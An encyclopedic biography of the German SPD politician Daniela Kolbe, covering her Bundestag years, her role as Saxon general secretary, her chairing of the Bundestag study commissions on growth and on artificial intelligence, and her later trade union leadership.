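# Daniela Kolbe: Leipzig politician, chair of two Bundestag commissions and trade union leader

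## From physics in Leipzig to the Bundestag, 2009–2021

Daniela Kolbe (born 22 February 1980) is a German physicist, politician and trade union leader from Leipzig. She sat in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, for the Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 2009 to 2021. She chaired two study commissions, temporary bodies in which members of parliament and outside experts examine a broad question. One dealt with growth and prosperity (2011–2013), the other with artificial intelligence (2018–2020). For three years she was also general secretary of the SPD in Saxony, the eastern state that includes Leipzig. After parliament she moved to the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), the umbrella body of eight unions. She signed DGB Sachsen's *Geschäftsbericht DGB Bezirk Sachsen 2022–2025* as deputy chair of the Saxon district. A conference in Dresden elected her chair on 24 January 2026,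 according to *Führungswechsel an der Spitze des DGB Sachsen* (2026), a press release from the Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft, the state's economics ministry.

Kolbe was born in Schleiz, a small town in Thuringia, then in East Germany. She was nine when the Berlin Wall fell. She studied physics at Leipzig University, and the city became her political base. In September 2009, at 29, she won her first seat in the Bundestag as a Social Democrat. Her party fell to 23 percent of the national vote in that election and went into opposition after eleven years in government.

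### District candidate, list member

Voters in a German federal election have two votes. The first is for a candidate in their district, and whoever gets the most votes wins, even with a small share. The second is for a party's list of candidates in their state. The second vote matters more for the balance of power because it determines how many seats each party gets overall. In Kolbe's time, a party's seats went first to candidates who had won their districts, then to candidates on its list, in order, until the seats ran out. A reform in 2023 ended the guarantee that a district winner gets a seat. Most politicians run both in a district and on a list, so someone who loses the district can still enter the Bundestag from the list, with the same rights as a district winner.

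Kolbe entered the Bundestag from the party list all three times. She was the SPD's candidate in Leipzig I, one of the city's two districts, but the Christian Democrats (CDU) won it each time, with Bettina Kudla in 2009 and 2013 and Jens Lehmann in 2017. Short biographies sometimes describe her as representing the district anyway. The federal returning officer's results page for the district, *Bundestag election 2021*, gives each party's share in 2021 and the change since 2017. The 2017 shares below are the 2021 share minus that change.

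| Leipzig I, percent | First votes 2017 | Second votes 2017 | First votes 2021 | Second votes 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 27.5 | 23.5 | 20.5 | 15.0 |
| AfD (far right) | 20.4 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| The Left | 19.5 | 19.4 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| SPD | 16.5 | 12.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| FDP (liberals) | 5.7 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Greens | 5.5 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 15.5 |

In 2017 Kolbe came fourth, eleven points behind Lehmann. Her share of first votes was 3.6 points higher than the SPD's share of second votes, which could mean that some people who did not vote SPD voted for her. But the CDU candidate also did better than his party, by 4 points, while the Greens and the FDP did worse on first votes than on second, which is usual when supporters of small parties give their first vote to a candidate from a bigger one. A candidate in fourth place is not an obvious choice for a tactical voter, though,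 and in 2021, when Holger Mann stood in her place, the SPD's first vote was slightly below its second. Some of the 3.6 points may well have been personal support for Kolbe, but the SPD's national standing differed too much between the two elections to say how many.

Kolbe had the same powers in parliament as directly elected members, but because she entered from the state list, she depended on the state party conference, which decides the list's order. The SPD won no districts in Saxony in these three elections, so its candidates there could enter the Bundestag only with a place near the top of the list.

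### Committee work

Kolbe spent her first term, from 2009 to 2013, on the Committee on Internal Affairs, whose work includes policing, citizenship and migration. The SPD was in opposition until the end of 2013, when it joined a coalition with Chancellor Angela Merkel's CDU. From 2014 until she left the Bundestag in 2021, Kolbe sat on the Committee on Labour and Social Affairs, which handles employment law, pensions and unemployment benefits. Between 2013 and 2015 she also chaired the group of SPD Bundestag members from the eastern states, which presses for eastern concerns within the parliamentary party.

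In July 2014 the Bundestag passed the best-known labour law of those years, Germany's first general minimum wage, set at 8.50 euros an hour. The coalition introduced it at the SPD's demand, and it was not a project of Kolbe's own. It mattered most in the east, where pay was lower and fewer employers were bound by union agreements. Opponents argued that employers would cut jobs that brought in less than 8.50 euros an hour, and that low pay would make the losses heaviest in the regions the law was supposed to help. Some economists forecast hundreds of thousands of lost jobs. Later research found higher pay at the bottom and no large fall in overall employment, although the number of very small part-time jobs did fall.

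### How a study commission works

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) prepares the Bundestag for decisions on a large subject before anybody has drafted a law, whereas ordinary committees work on bills. The Bundestag added these commissions to its rules of procedure in 1969. A majority can set one up, and the Bundestag must do so if a quarter of its members demand it.

About half the members of a typical commission are members of parliament, and the rest are outside experts, such as professors or people from companies, unions and associations. The parliamentary groups try to agree on the names. If they cannot, each group nominates members in proportion to its size. In practice each party brings its own experts, who vote on the report alongside the politicians. An economist nominated by the SPD is free to disagree with the party, but the SPD chose that economist knowing roughly what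 to expect, so contested votes often split along party lines.

The groups also share out the chairs, broadly by size, so a member of the opposition can hold one, as Kolbe did in 2011. The chair prepares and runs the meetings, speaks for the commission in public and looks for wording that enough members can accept. But the chair does not pick the members, has only one vote and cannot decide the report's content. A commission's findings are therefore poor evidence of what its chair thinks. A study commission can invite people, hold hearings and pay for expert studies, but it cannot compel witnesses to appear, as a committee of inquiry, the Bundestag's body for investigating scandals, can.

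Project groups do most of the drafting. Each works on one part of the subject for some months, then brings a text to the full commission, which can change it before voting. Members who lose the vote can write a dissenting statement (*Sondervotum*), which the commission prints in the report. These range from a few lines on a single sentence to what amounts to a rival chapter. This arrangement lets a divided commission finish its work, but it also reduces the pressure to compromise, because the losing side knows its view will be printed anyway.

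The commission has to deliver its report early enough for the full Bundestag to debate it before the next election. If it cannot finish, it submits an interim report, and the Bundestag decides whether the work should continue. Neither parliament nor the government has to act on the recommendations, which can become law only if a ministry or parliamentary group turns them into a bill. If a report arrives near the end of a term, acting on it is mostly left to the next Bundestag, which did not commission it.

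### General secretary in Saxony

Some accounts say Kolbe joined the Saxon party leadership in 2014, under the state chair Martin Dulig. According to the results in SPD Sachsen's *Vorwärts* (2014), that year's party conference confirmed Dulig as chair with 82.7 percent, and the other leading posts went to Petra Köpping and Eva-Maria Stange as deputies, Sven Schulze as treasurer and Dirk Panter as general secretary. The conference elected the ordinary members of the executive the next morning, and Kolbe can have been at most one of these.

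Her own term as general secretary began a year later. By then the SPD was governing Saxony as the CDU's junior partner, and Panter had taken over the party's group in the state parliament. Dulig (2015), speaking to the state conference on 7 November, thanked Panter for having managed the coalition talks as general secretary. Kolbe wrote in the autumn of 2018 that she had done the job for three years, which puts her start at or very near that conference. (Panter, later the state's economics minister, was the one who congratulated her in 2026 on her election at the DGB.)

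A general secretary runs the party's organisation and campaigns and argues its case in public. Kolbe said she had moderated the party internally and represented it to the outside. Both tasks were difficult in 2018. After its worst national result since the war, the SPD had ruled out another coalition with Merkel, then negotiated one. In March, two thirds of the members who voted approved it. The party's youth wing, the Jusos, had campaigned against it. They argued that the SPD kept losing voters because people could no longer tell it apart from the CDU, and that it could only recover in opposition.

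In her editorial that spring, in the March/April issue of SPD Sachsen's *SachsenVorwärts* (2018), Kolbe took the other line. She argued that the party could not put off its renewal and had to take it on alongside its other tasks, which would be "a hard piece of work". Her diagnosis was close to that of the Jusos, but she did not explain in the editorial how a party could renew itself while defending a government's compromises, which was the Jusos' central point.

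The editorial was more confident about Saxony. It praised the party for having "done a lot for education" with a package of measures for teachers, and named internal security as another area where the groundwork was done. The teacher package is a fair example of governing with the CDU. Saxony was short of teachers and had been losing applicants to states that offered them the status and pensions of civil servants. The package gave that status to teachers up to the age of 42. Older colleagues, many of whom had kept the schools running through difficult years, did the same work without it and complained of a two-class staff room. Even Sabine Friedel, the SPD's education spokesperson in the state parliament, qualified her approval when the paper asked whether she was satisfied.

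The autumn 2018 issue of SPD Sachsen's newspaper, *Sachsenvorwärts*, gives some idea of the organisation Kolbe was about to hand over. Dulig had been touring the state with a kitchen table where visitors could sit and argue with him. He had held 14 such evenings so far that year, including one in Chemnitz on 18 September, shortly after far-right riots there. The party was collecting signatures for schools that would keep children together beyond primary school. It had prepared a motion on digital policy for its Dresden conference and wanted to debate a national commission on what eastern Germans had gone through after reunification. *Sachsenvorwärts* said the commission would not ask who was to blame, presumably because critics expected it to. Henning Homann, the candidate to succeed Kolbe, was about to ask the newspaper's readers for their votes. He told the paper that the party's state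 office had steadily sharpened its profile and that the organisation was well prepared for the 2019 election.

In the same issue, Kolbe wrote that she would not stand again because she wanted more time for her family and had taken on the chair of the Bundestag's commission on artificial intelligence. She said the decision had not been easy and that she would miss one of the most exciting jobs a party has to offer. She asked members to vote for Homann, who succeeded her.

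She stayed on as chair of the commission preparing the state party's programme. In the election on 1 September 2019, the SPD won 7.7 percent, its worst result in the state up to then. It would be unfair to blame the programme for much of that, because the party was also doing badly nationally and the campaign had turned into a race between the CDU and the AfD. The SPD still stayed in government, as the smallest of three partners beside the CDU and the Greens.

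### Leaving the Bundestag

That same autumn Kolbe announced that she would not stand in the 2021 federal election. Sources usually date the announcement to September 2019. Some references date the newspaper reports about it to September and October 2020, but 2020 cannot be right for the report in the tabloid *Bild*, because the article's serial number is lower than those the paper was using in the spring of that year, which fits a date of October 2019.

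In her 2018 letter, Kolbe explained why she was giving up a party post. One of her two reasons was that she had more to do in parliament, and she wrote that she was looking forward to it, so the letter doesn't establish why she made her decision a year later. Family may have been a reason again, or the state of the party, or ten years in the job.

The early announcement gave the Leipzig SPD two years to find a successor. Kolbe served out her term, and the commission on artificial intelligence took up the first of those years. In September 2021 Holger Mann, until then a member of the state parliament, ran for the SPD in Leipzig I. The party won the national election, but Mann lost the district by 519 votes, with 33,588 first votes to Lehmann's 34,107. He entered the Bundestag from the state list, as Kolbe had done three times.

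## Chairing the commission on growth and prosperity, 2011–2013

Kolbe was 30 and in her second year in the Bundestag when she became chair of the study commission "Growth, Prosperity, Quality of Life" in January 2011. In a joint dissenting statement at the end of the commission's work, her party, the Social Democrats (SPD), and the Greens wrote that they had jointly initiated the commission in autumn 2010 and then persuaded the governing parties, Merkel's CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP, to co-sponsor it. The Left did not sign the motion, because the CDU/CSU refused on principle to table a motion with that party.

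### What parliament wanted to know

The Bundestag asked the commission whether gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, was a good enough measure of prosperity, and wanted a new measure that also included social and ecological conditions. Governments and newspapers often use GDP to judge how well people live, but it leaves out most unpaid work. Childcare adds to GDP when a nursery provides it, for example, but not when a parent does it at home. Environmental damage does not lower GDP, and can raise it when somebody pays for repairs.

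The other main question was whether an economy can grow without using more resources, which economists call decoupling. Decoupling is relative if resource use still grows but more slowly than the economy, and absolute if resource use falls. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf des Gesamtberichts der Enquete-Kommission „Wachstum, Wohlstand, Lebensqualität“* (2013), the draft of the final report, parliament also wanted to know whether Germany's economy and welfare state could cope with low growth. This was perhaps the hardest question, since pensions, health insurance and public budgets all rely on rising incomes.

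The commission had 34 members, 17 from parliament and 17 experts. The CDU/CSU held six of the parliamentary seats, the SPD four, the FDP three, and the Left and the Greens two each. Including the experts each side had nominated, the coalition had 18 votes and the opposition 16 if everyone attended and voted with their own side. The first 17 experts were all men. More than a hundred women in the Bundestag backed a motion against this, and the parties later replaced three departing experts with women.

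### How much had to change

All the parties in the commission accepted that growth was not an end in itself, and none called for the economy to shrink. They disagreed about how far Germany had to change its economic system, and they stated their positions most plainly at the last session, on 15 April 2013. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll 31. Sitzung* (2013) is the official summary of that debate.

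The CDU/CSU and FDP wanted to gradually develop the "social market economy", Germany's post-war model of competitive markets with a welfare state. The economist Karl-Heinz Paqué, who presented the coalition's text, called it a tamed capitalism that had already absorbed reunification and a good deal of environmental reform. He also saw problems, including asset bubbles, public debt and a moderate but clear shift in the distribution of income. He saw education as the remedy for that shift, because social policy could only correct inequality afterwards. He also warned that a state that tightens its rules before others do may drive companies abroad. Another expert, André Habisch, backed the coalition's text, arguing that politicians cannot foresee much, so detailed intervention in something as complex as the environment often backfires.

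Speaking for the SPD, Edelgard Bulmahn said that gradual steps would not be enough, because climate change, the financial crisis and the gap between rich and poor required a basic reorientation, with economic, ecological and social goals on an equal footing. She also complained that existing measures contradicted each other. The Greens agreed with most of this but differed among themselves on growth. Hermann Ott considered it useless even as a means, because it had not delivered the social justice that politicians had promised. Thomas Gambke protested that nobody in the opposition was against growth.

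The Left wanted a "social-ecological transformation". Its member Ulla Lötzer said this meant judging progress by lower poverty, lasting jobs and a smaller burden on nature, and stressed that it did not mean zero growth. In its own dissenting statement, the Left called for higher inheritance tax and for taxes on wealth and financial transactions. The SPD and Bündnis 90/Die Grünen also used the phrase and wanted a financial transaction tax, so the Left was much closer to them than any of the three parties was to the coalition.

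The project group on growth had split over this a year earlier. From the spring of 2012 its coalition and opposition members wrote separate reports, and each side brought a long draft to the commission that autumn. They disagreed even about what had happened to inequality. The coalition members wrote that income gaps had widened only very moderately since the 1960s, mainly because households had become smaller, while the opposition members wrote that inequality of income and wealth had risen noticeably since the mid-1990s. Both statements could be true, since a slow rise over fifty years can include a steep one over the last fifteen, but each side had picked the period that suited its policy.

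### The indicator set

The project group on measuring prosperity, to which Kolbe belonged, remained in agreement for longer. Early in 2012 the commission agreed unanimously to propose a set of indicators rather than a single index. On 28 January 2013 the group presented a set of ten lead indicators, nine "warning lamps" and one "notice lamp" for unpaid work. The warning lamps were background statistics that the public would see only when they got worse or crossed a threshold.

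| Area | Lead indicators | Lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Material prosperity | GDP per head; income distribution (ratio of high to low incomes); public debt | Net investment; distribution of wealth; financial stability of the private sector; unpaid work |
| Social conditions and participation | Employment rate; share completing upper secondary education; life expectancy; a World Bank index of political freedom and participation | Underemployment; further training; years of healthy life |
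| Ecology | Germany's greenhouse gas emissions; Germany's nitrogen surplus; an index of bird numbers in Germany | The same three worldwide |

The ecological indicators came from research by Johan Rockström and colleagues on "planetary boundaries", limits within which the Earth's natural systems should remain stable. The commission chose the three that humanity had already crossed: climate change, species loss and the nitrogen cycle. Excess nitrogen, much of it from fertiliser, damages soil and water. The Bundestag's draft report gives a global surplus of 121 million tonnes against a limit of 35 million. The commission used birds to measure biodiversity as a whole because nobody had a better figure that countries could compare.

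Marc Oliver Bettzüge, one of the experts, objected to making the German figures the lead indicators and the global ones only warning lamps. Climate change affects life in Germany through the world's emissions, of which Germany's are a small part. National emissions can also fall because factories move abroad or the population shrinks. Kolbe replied that both approaches had a certain logic, and that the majority had chosen the figures German politicians could influence. Her reply has some force if the purpose is to hold a German government to account, but it does not address the emissions that move abroad with factories. The draft report concedes this problem and recommends correcting the figure for imports and exports once current data exist.

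### Who objected, and why

The Left and the Greens thought twenty numbers were far too many. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll 27. Sitzung* (2013), the minutes of the January meeting, Matthias Birkwald of the Left made the point by reading them all out as though on the evening news. The Left proposed a "trio" of average gross wages, the distribution of wealth, and the ecological footprint, which estimates how much productive land and water a population needs for what it consumes. The Greens proposed a "prosperity compass" of GDP per head, income distribution, the footprint, and how satisfied people say they are with their lives.

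Supporters of the larger set answered that people who can read a car dashboard can cope with ten figures, and Bulmahn was annoyed that anyone doubted it. This somewhat missed the objection, which was more about what would get reported than about what citizens could understand. Norbert Reuter, an expert on the opposition side, argued that GDP dominates because it is one number, and that only something equally compact could compete with it. Meinhard Miegel, a social scientist and long-standing critic of growth, predicted that everyone would go on using GDP alone. The group had commissioned a survey of journalists, whose answers gave some support to both sides. They found a single, regularly published number the easiest to report, but preferred a limited set if the single number had no clear meaning.

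The smaller sets also had problems. Christoph Schmidt, an economist, pointed out that average wages rise when companies move low-paid jobs abroad, so the Left's first indicator could improve because people had lost their jobs. The commission's majority also rejected the footprint, objecting that the weights used to combine forests, fishing grounds and carbon emissions in one figure were hidden in its method. More intensive farming could also improve a country's balance without anyone using fewer resources. The Left replied that the separate data were public and that no indicator replaces intelligent policy. It considered the footprint too telling to give up, since it showed that humanity would need about 2.6 Earths if everyone lived as Germans do.

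There was also a dispute about the mandate. Parliament had asked the commission to examine how to combine the different factors in a common indicator, and Birkwald and Miegel argued that a list of twenty did not answer that request. Stefanie Vogelsang of the CDU/CSU, who chaired the project group, pointed to another passage, which asked for a basis for judging political decisions by economic, ecological and social criteria. The two passages do support different approaches, and the unanimous decision of 2012 had already favoured Vogelsang's reading.

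Near the end of the debate, Kolbe spoke as a member of the group. She said that she too had imagined some things differently but was very satisfied with the compromise. She argued that ten indicators was already a strict selection, since experts in the European Union were discussing 200 to 300 indicators of quality of life, and that too much would be lost with fewer. She asked the Left and the Greens to consider voting for the set, as a signal to the media, if their own proposals failed.

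They did not change their minds, and the commission adopted the indicator chapter with six votes against and one abstention. The minutes don't break down the vote by party, but according to *SPD und Bündnis 90/Die Grünen*, the majority came from the CDU/CSU, the FDP and the SPD. The Left and the Greens together had eight seats, including experts, so they probably cast most of the six votes against. Miegel, who also wrote a dissenting statement, may have cast another.

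Kolbe defended the compromise in public but also put her reservations on record. The contents list of the Bundestag's draft report includes a dissenting statement by Kolbe, Bulmahn and the expert Michael Müller on the indicator set, "especially ecology". In January Müller had regretted that the set included nothing on the scarcity of resources such as oil.

### Growth and resource use

The commission agreed more on decoupling than it had on growth. Its members concluded that relative decoupling was not enough and that humanity's use of resources had to fall in absolute terms. They also agreed that better technology would not achieve this by itself. When a car needs less fuel, for example, driving becomes cheaper and people may drive more, which cancels part of the saving (the rebound effect).

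They also disagreed about what to do. On climate policy, the majority preferred the European emissions trading system, which caps the total greenhouse gas emissions of power stations and factories and lets companies trade the permits. The advantage of a cap is that rebound cannot push emissions above it in the industries it covers. The opposition called emissions trading indispensable but wanted other measures as well, such as a German climate protection law and support for particular technologies. It also wanted Germany to lead by example. Florian Bernschneider of the FDP doubted that this would achieve much if other countries did not follow.

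### The last session

The commission met for the last time on 15 April 2013, after 28 months, with one chapter still open. The chapter dealt with the basic rules of the economy, and the coalition and the opposition each had their own version. Kolbe had allowed about three quarters of an hour for it, until two o'clock.

Miegel called the situation absurd. He said the two sides essentially agreed and had produced rival texts only because they had lacked the time to discuss them. One side wrote "transformation" and the other "fundamental further development", terms he thought could mean the same thing. Kolbe invited him to propose a solution. Miegel suggested continuing in writing, but admitted that this would be difficult for a commission about to dissolve. Paqué disagreed with him, saying that the two sides recommended different measures and that the coalition did not want a great transformation.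 Kolbe closed the discussion and called the vote. A majority adopted the coalition's chapter with 15 votes against, and the opposition's version went into the report as a dissenting statement.

Miegel had a point about the time. Bulmahn had to explain in the debate that she had replied to an old draft, because the coalition's new one had not reached her before the meeting. Paqué himself noticed that the opposition now wrote of "readjustment", which brought it closer to the coalition. But the project group on growth had split along the same line a year earlier, when there was still plenty of time. The 15 votes against were also only one fewer than the opposition's full strength. More time might have shortened the list of differences, but it would probably not have produced a common chapter.

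A smaller dispute the same afternoon went better. Ott objected that readers might misunderstand a phrase about possible reactions to the global environmental crisis. Kolbe led the members through several alternatives until they agreed unanimously to write that the commission did not want these reactions, and that they would become more likely without the necessary reforms.

She also spoke for her party once, after Ulrich Brand, an expert, proposed adding a text on feminist views of prosperity, covering care work and other unpaid labour. Kolbe said the SPD's members valued the text and agreed that the commission had neglected the subject, but would not vote for the text because they disagreed with some of its points. The majority rejected it, and Brand had it printed as a dissenting statement.

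The members still had to name the indicators and chose "W3 indicators", with the W standing for *Wohlstand* (prosperity), well-being or welfare and the 3 for the three areas. Martin Jänicke, an environmental policy expert, asked why the logo showed ecology in yellow and not in green. Kolbe assured him that there had been an intense debate, possibly not to everyone's satisfaction. Vogelsang said that the colours were those of the German flag, and that there had been no two-thirds majority to add green to the constitution.

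The commission then adopted the whole report unanimously. The members agreed less than this suggests, since the text they voted for included about 60 dissenting statements.

### Kolbe's foreword

The Deutscher Bundestag (2013) issued Kolbe's foreword to the report as a commission paper on the same day. It is her fullest known statement on growth, but she wrote it as chair for all the members, so it is bound to be milder than a speech.

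Kolbe begins by noting that women born in 1980, as she was, could expect to live to about 76, so with luck she would see the world of 2050 and its nine billion people. She considers it far from certain that societies will give them all a good life without ruining the environment. In the countries that industrialised early, she writes, people became more satisfied as they became richer, but only up to a certain income. She concludes from this that prosperity is more than material wealth, and that growth does not automatically bring more wealth for everyone, more justice or a solution to ecological problems.

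Kolbe argues that setting the indicators side by side makes conflicts between goals visible and forces politicians to give better reasons for their decisions than they often do. The questions include whether growth makes a society more or less unequal, whether paying off public debt reduces employment, and whether cutting emissions lowers incomes or climate change will do more harm to growth. She hoped for a clearer culture of accountability, which she believed would improve the standing of representative democracy.

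The indicators can do less than this suggests. They can show that emissions and incomes fell in the same year, but not whether one caused the other, and Kolbe's questions are about causes. Because the ten figures have no agreed weights, a government can also talk only about those that improved. The Greens objected that the set had no target values, and without a target it is hard to say that anyone has failed. The proposal would also have required little of politicians. The commission recommended that the government comment on the figures regularly. The SPD had wanted to make this an annual duty, but the coalition's majority prevented it. Still, the government would at least have had to address inequality and nitrogen in the same document as GDP, and this more modest version of Kolbe's argument seems right.

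Kolbe writes that the report's agreed results "may appear hesitant" when measured against the problems, but are very respectable given the difficulty of the mandate. She cites the proposals on financial markets and on the social conditions for sustainable consumption as examples of surprisingly wide agreement, although she had also signed a dissenting statement on the consumption chapter.

Kolbe's party, the SPD, was more critical. Together with Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, it wrote that the commission had not dealt with its real task of working out how to run an economy and a society without putting resource-consuming growth first. The two parties added that the commission had not answered the question of what drives and compels growth. Kolbe's foreword does not mention this gap, although it concerned a central part of the mandate.

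### Reception and later use

Much of the press was disappointed and thought the members had been too timid about growth. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the members themselves in the closing debate at the last session, according to the Bundestag's minutes. Jänicke said the commission had been too large, that politicians had partly dominated the academics, and that members of parliament who hardly ever came to meetings had decided votes. Dietmar Hexel, an expert from the DGB's national leadership, was disappointed that the members had not agreed on concrete recommendations. Kolbe's deputy, Matthias Zimmer of the CDU, said curiosity had often started to lead members into discussion across party lines, but somebody had stopped it each time. Bettzüge complained that digital technology had almost disappeared from the debates. Five years later, Kolbe took on a commission on artificial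 intelligence.

Few of them blamed the chair. Ott, a Green, said Kolbe had led the commission very well although she was new to the Bundestag. Praise at a farewell does not prove much, but Ott harshly criticized the coalition in the same session and had no party reason to be polite to Kolbe.

After the SPD returned to government, the new coalition did not adopt the W3 indicators as its regular measure of prosperity. It held a public consultation on quality of life in 2015 and published a report the following year with 46 indicators of its own, more than twice as many as the W3 set, which the Left and the Greens had already found too long. Since 2022 the government's annual economic report has also included a selection of social and environmental indicators. This is close to what the commission had in mind, though the indicators are different. Headlines still focus on GDP, as Miegel had predicted.

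## Chairing the commission on artificial intelligence, 2018–2020

In May 2018 the leaders of the CDU/CSU and SPD groups in the Bundestag agreed to set up a study commission on artificial intelligence (AI). In a short paper, the CSU-Landesgruppe's *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018), they called AI the biggest technological driver of digitalisation and said it could learn, unlike earlier software, which follows a fixed program. The working title mentioned only "social responsibility and economic potential", but the parties had added social and ecological potential by the vote on 28 June. The CDU/CSU, the SPD, the FDP and the Left set up the commission by joint resolution, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018). Eight years earlier, the CDU/CSU had refused to co-sponsor the growth commission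 with the Left.

The new commission first met on 27 September 2018, with 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. Its mandate was to work out "concrete proposals" for politicians and identify where the state had to act, in Germany, in Europe and internationally. Christmann, Gehring and colleagues' *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, a later parliamentary question from the Greens, quotes this mandate.

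The chair went to the SPD, though it is not clear why the party picked Kolbe. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018), which presented the party's team on 11 September, named its experts and its spokesman on the commission, René Röspel, but did not mention her. Still, she was an unsurprising choice, as a physicist who sat on the labour committee and had chaired a study commission before.

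Unlike in 2011, the SPD was governing with the CDU/CSU, so the proposals would go to ministers from Kolbe's own party, and a dispute between the commission's two largest groups was also a dispute within the government. Röspel spoke for the SPD's members and made most of the party's statements about the commission's work.

### Six project groups

As of June 2020, each of the six parliamentary groups, including the AfD, chaired one project group, according to the membership list of the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz (2020).

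| Project group | Chair | First findings |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | December 2019 |
| The state | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Left) | December 2019 |
| Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | December 2019 |
| Work, education and research | René Röspel (SPD) | September 2020 |
| Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | September 2020 |
| Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | September 2020 |

The CDU/CSU had nominated seven of the experts, the SPD four and the other groups two each. The SPD's four included the robotics researcher Sami Haddadin and Lothar Schröder, from the national executive of the service union ver.di. The CDU/CSU's seven included Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the digital industry association.

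Kolbe was a full member of the health group and a deputy member of the group on work. The health group wanted a national strategy for AI in medicine, with funding settled for five years. It proposed that patients should be able to release their data for research voluntarily and in stages, and to withdraw their consent later. It also proposed that patients should be able to refuse the use of AI in their own treatment. Kolbe helped draft these proposals, but none of them can be attributed to her in particular.

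### Openness and pace

The commission published its first results, summaries from three groups, on 18 December 2019, almost 15 months after its first meeting. Röspel used the occasion to criticise some members, without naming them. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019), he wrote that the commission's task was to show that AI can bring more opportunities than risks, that some members had not always understood this, and that the subject was too important for "political games and indiscretions".

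A complaint about indiscretions makes sense only if the members had meant to keep part of their work confidential. His account of the task is also odd, because a commission that already knows the opportunities outweigh the risks has little left to study. At the first meeting he had instead promised a balanced debate that would name both opportunities and risks, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018).

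The summaries also appeared without the dissenting statements, which made the commission look more united than it was. The summary on work, which the Bundestag put online in September 2020, carries a note that it reflects the majority's position and that the dissenting statements would follow only in the final report.

The Greens were more worried about pace. In March 2020 Christmann and colleagues sent the government thirty questions about its response to the first three sets of recommendations. Christmann had chaired the commission's health group. An earlier study commission, on the internet and digital society, had reported in 2013, and as far as the Greens knew the government had never taken up its proposals. They thought it would be "fatal" to leave AI to the next parliament. Röspel's group, which worked from October 2019 to June 2020, wrote that it had too little time and had barely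 begun to discuss the future of social insurance. It suggested that another body take over the subject.

On 28 September 2020 the commission presented its results in a Bundestag building in Berlin, with a livestream and a website for questions. Kolbe opened the event with the moderator. The programme, the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), gave the experts an hour and a half on three panels and the politicians half an hour at the end. This split was sensible for an audience that wanted to learn about AI, but each party had only about five minutes to explain where it disagreed.

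A month later, on 28 October, Kolbe handed the final report to the president of the Bundestag, Wolfgang Schäuble. The photographs in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020) show representatives of all six parliamentary groups beside her. Despite the pandemic, the commission had kept to its timetable, which scheduled the report for after the summer of 2020. The report went before parliament in early November.

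### What the commission recommended

The report runs to about 800 pages. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who published a selection of extracts for trade unionists, counted 94 meetings of the commission and its groups, 71 dissenting statements and six replies to them. They admitted that the report as a whole was almost impossible to take in.

The commission wanted Germany to work for a single European approach to regulating the risks of AI, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. It wanted to keep the balance European data protection law had struck between privacy and innovation, and to clarify how the law applied to learning systems where companies were unsure. It also asked the government to examine whether deliberately re-identifying people from anonymised data should be a crime.

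The commission concluded that public authorities cannot use neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI, for discretionary decisions as long as the networks remain a black box. German courts must be able to review what the state does to a citizen, and to review a discretionary decision, they need to know the reasons for it. Neural networks could not supply those reasons. Full automation was possible only where a law expressly allowed it and prescribed the result once certain conditions were met.

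The work group found that companies used AI less than the public debate suggested. In 2020 only 6 percent of German companies had introduced it, and another 22 percent were testing it or planning to. The group was careful about predicting the effect on jobs. Earlier waves of automation had created more work than they destroyed, but AI could affect mental work that had not been automated before, and there was little research yet. Röspel was more definite in public, citing a government estimate in December 2019 of 1.8 million jobs lost and 2.3 million gained. The group's caution seems more justified, since nobody in 2019 had the evidence for such exact figures.

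Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a mammoth work that would serve as a reference for years, though the association had its own expert on the commission. In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, Hoffmann (2020) found the answers unconvincing and wrote that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. That criticism is too harsh on the work group, whose proposals for employees were specific enough to compare with a law passed seven months later, but fairer to the media group, which suggested a digital tax without explaining what it would look like.

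### Where the parties split

The majority wanted to avoid a "blanket suspicion" of AI and to keep rules proportionate by limiting them to high-risk uses. How transparent a system had to be would depend on how it could affect people, so a program that helps decide on loans would need to be more transparent than one that suggests songs. The SPD wanted to go further and create an "algorithm TÜV", named after the inspection bodies that check German cars for roadworthiness. Its inspectors would have examined software that rates borrowers or job applicants, to prevent discrimination. Hoffmann reported that the members could not agree on this. Most people would call the SPD's examples high-risk anyway, so the two sides may have disagreed less about which systems needed checking than about who should check them.

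The SPD's main concern was employees' say over AI at work. Germany already gave works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a right to be consulted or asked for consent on many company decisions. The work group's majority argued that this was not enough for a system that keeps learning after the company has bought it. It wanted employees' representatives to help define what a system is for and how to configure it, and to keep their influence while it runs. It also wanted them to have a say over workload, a right to propose training, and easy access to outside experts at the employer's or the public's expense. The majority also said that people had to keep making the decisions about staff.

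Employers generally answered that works councils already had strong rights and that more rights would slow down companies that were late in adopting AI. Sascha Stowasser, who heads a research institute close to the metal industry's employers, made a similar argument to the work group. He considered the existing workplace health and safety laws sufficient for AI and thought only the technical rules under them needed updating, for devices such as data glasses.

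Schröder later used traffic-light colours to grade the commission's report against 21 demands from ver.di, giving 15 greens, four yellows and two reds. The reds were for state-funded part-time work during training and for the protection of whistleblowers. A separate data protection law for employees got a yellow. Schröder had helped to write the report, and a green meant only that the commission shared the aim. Even so, the result is surprisingly good for a union, given that the CDU/CSU had the most seats on the commission.

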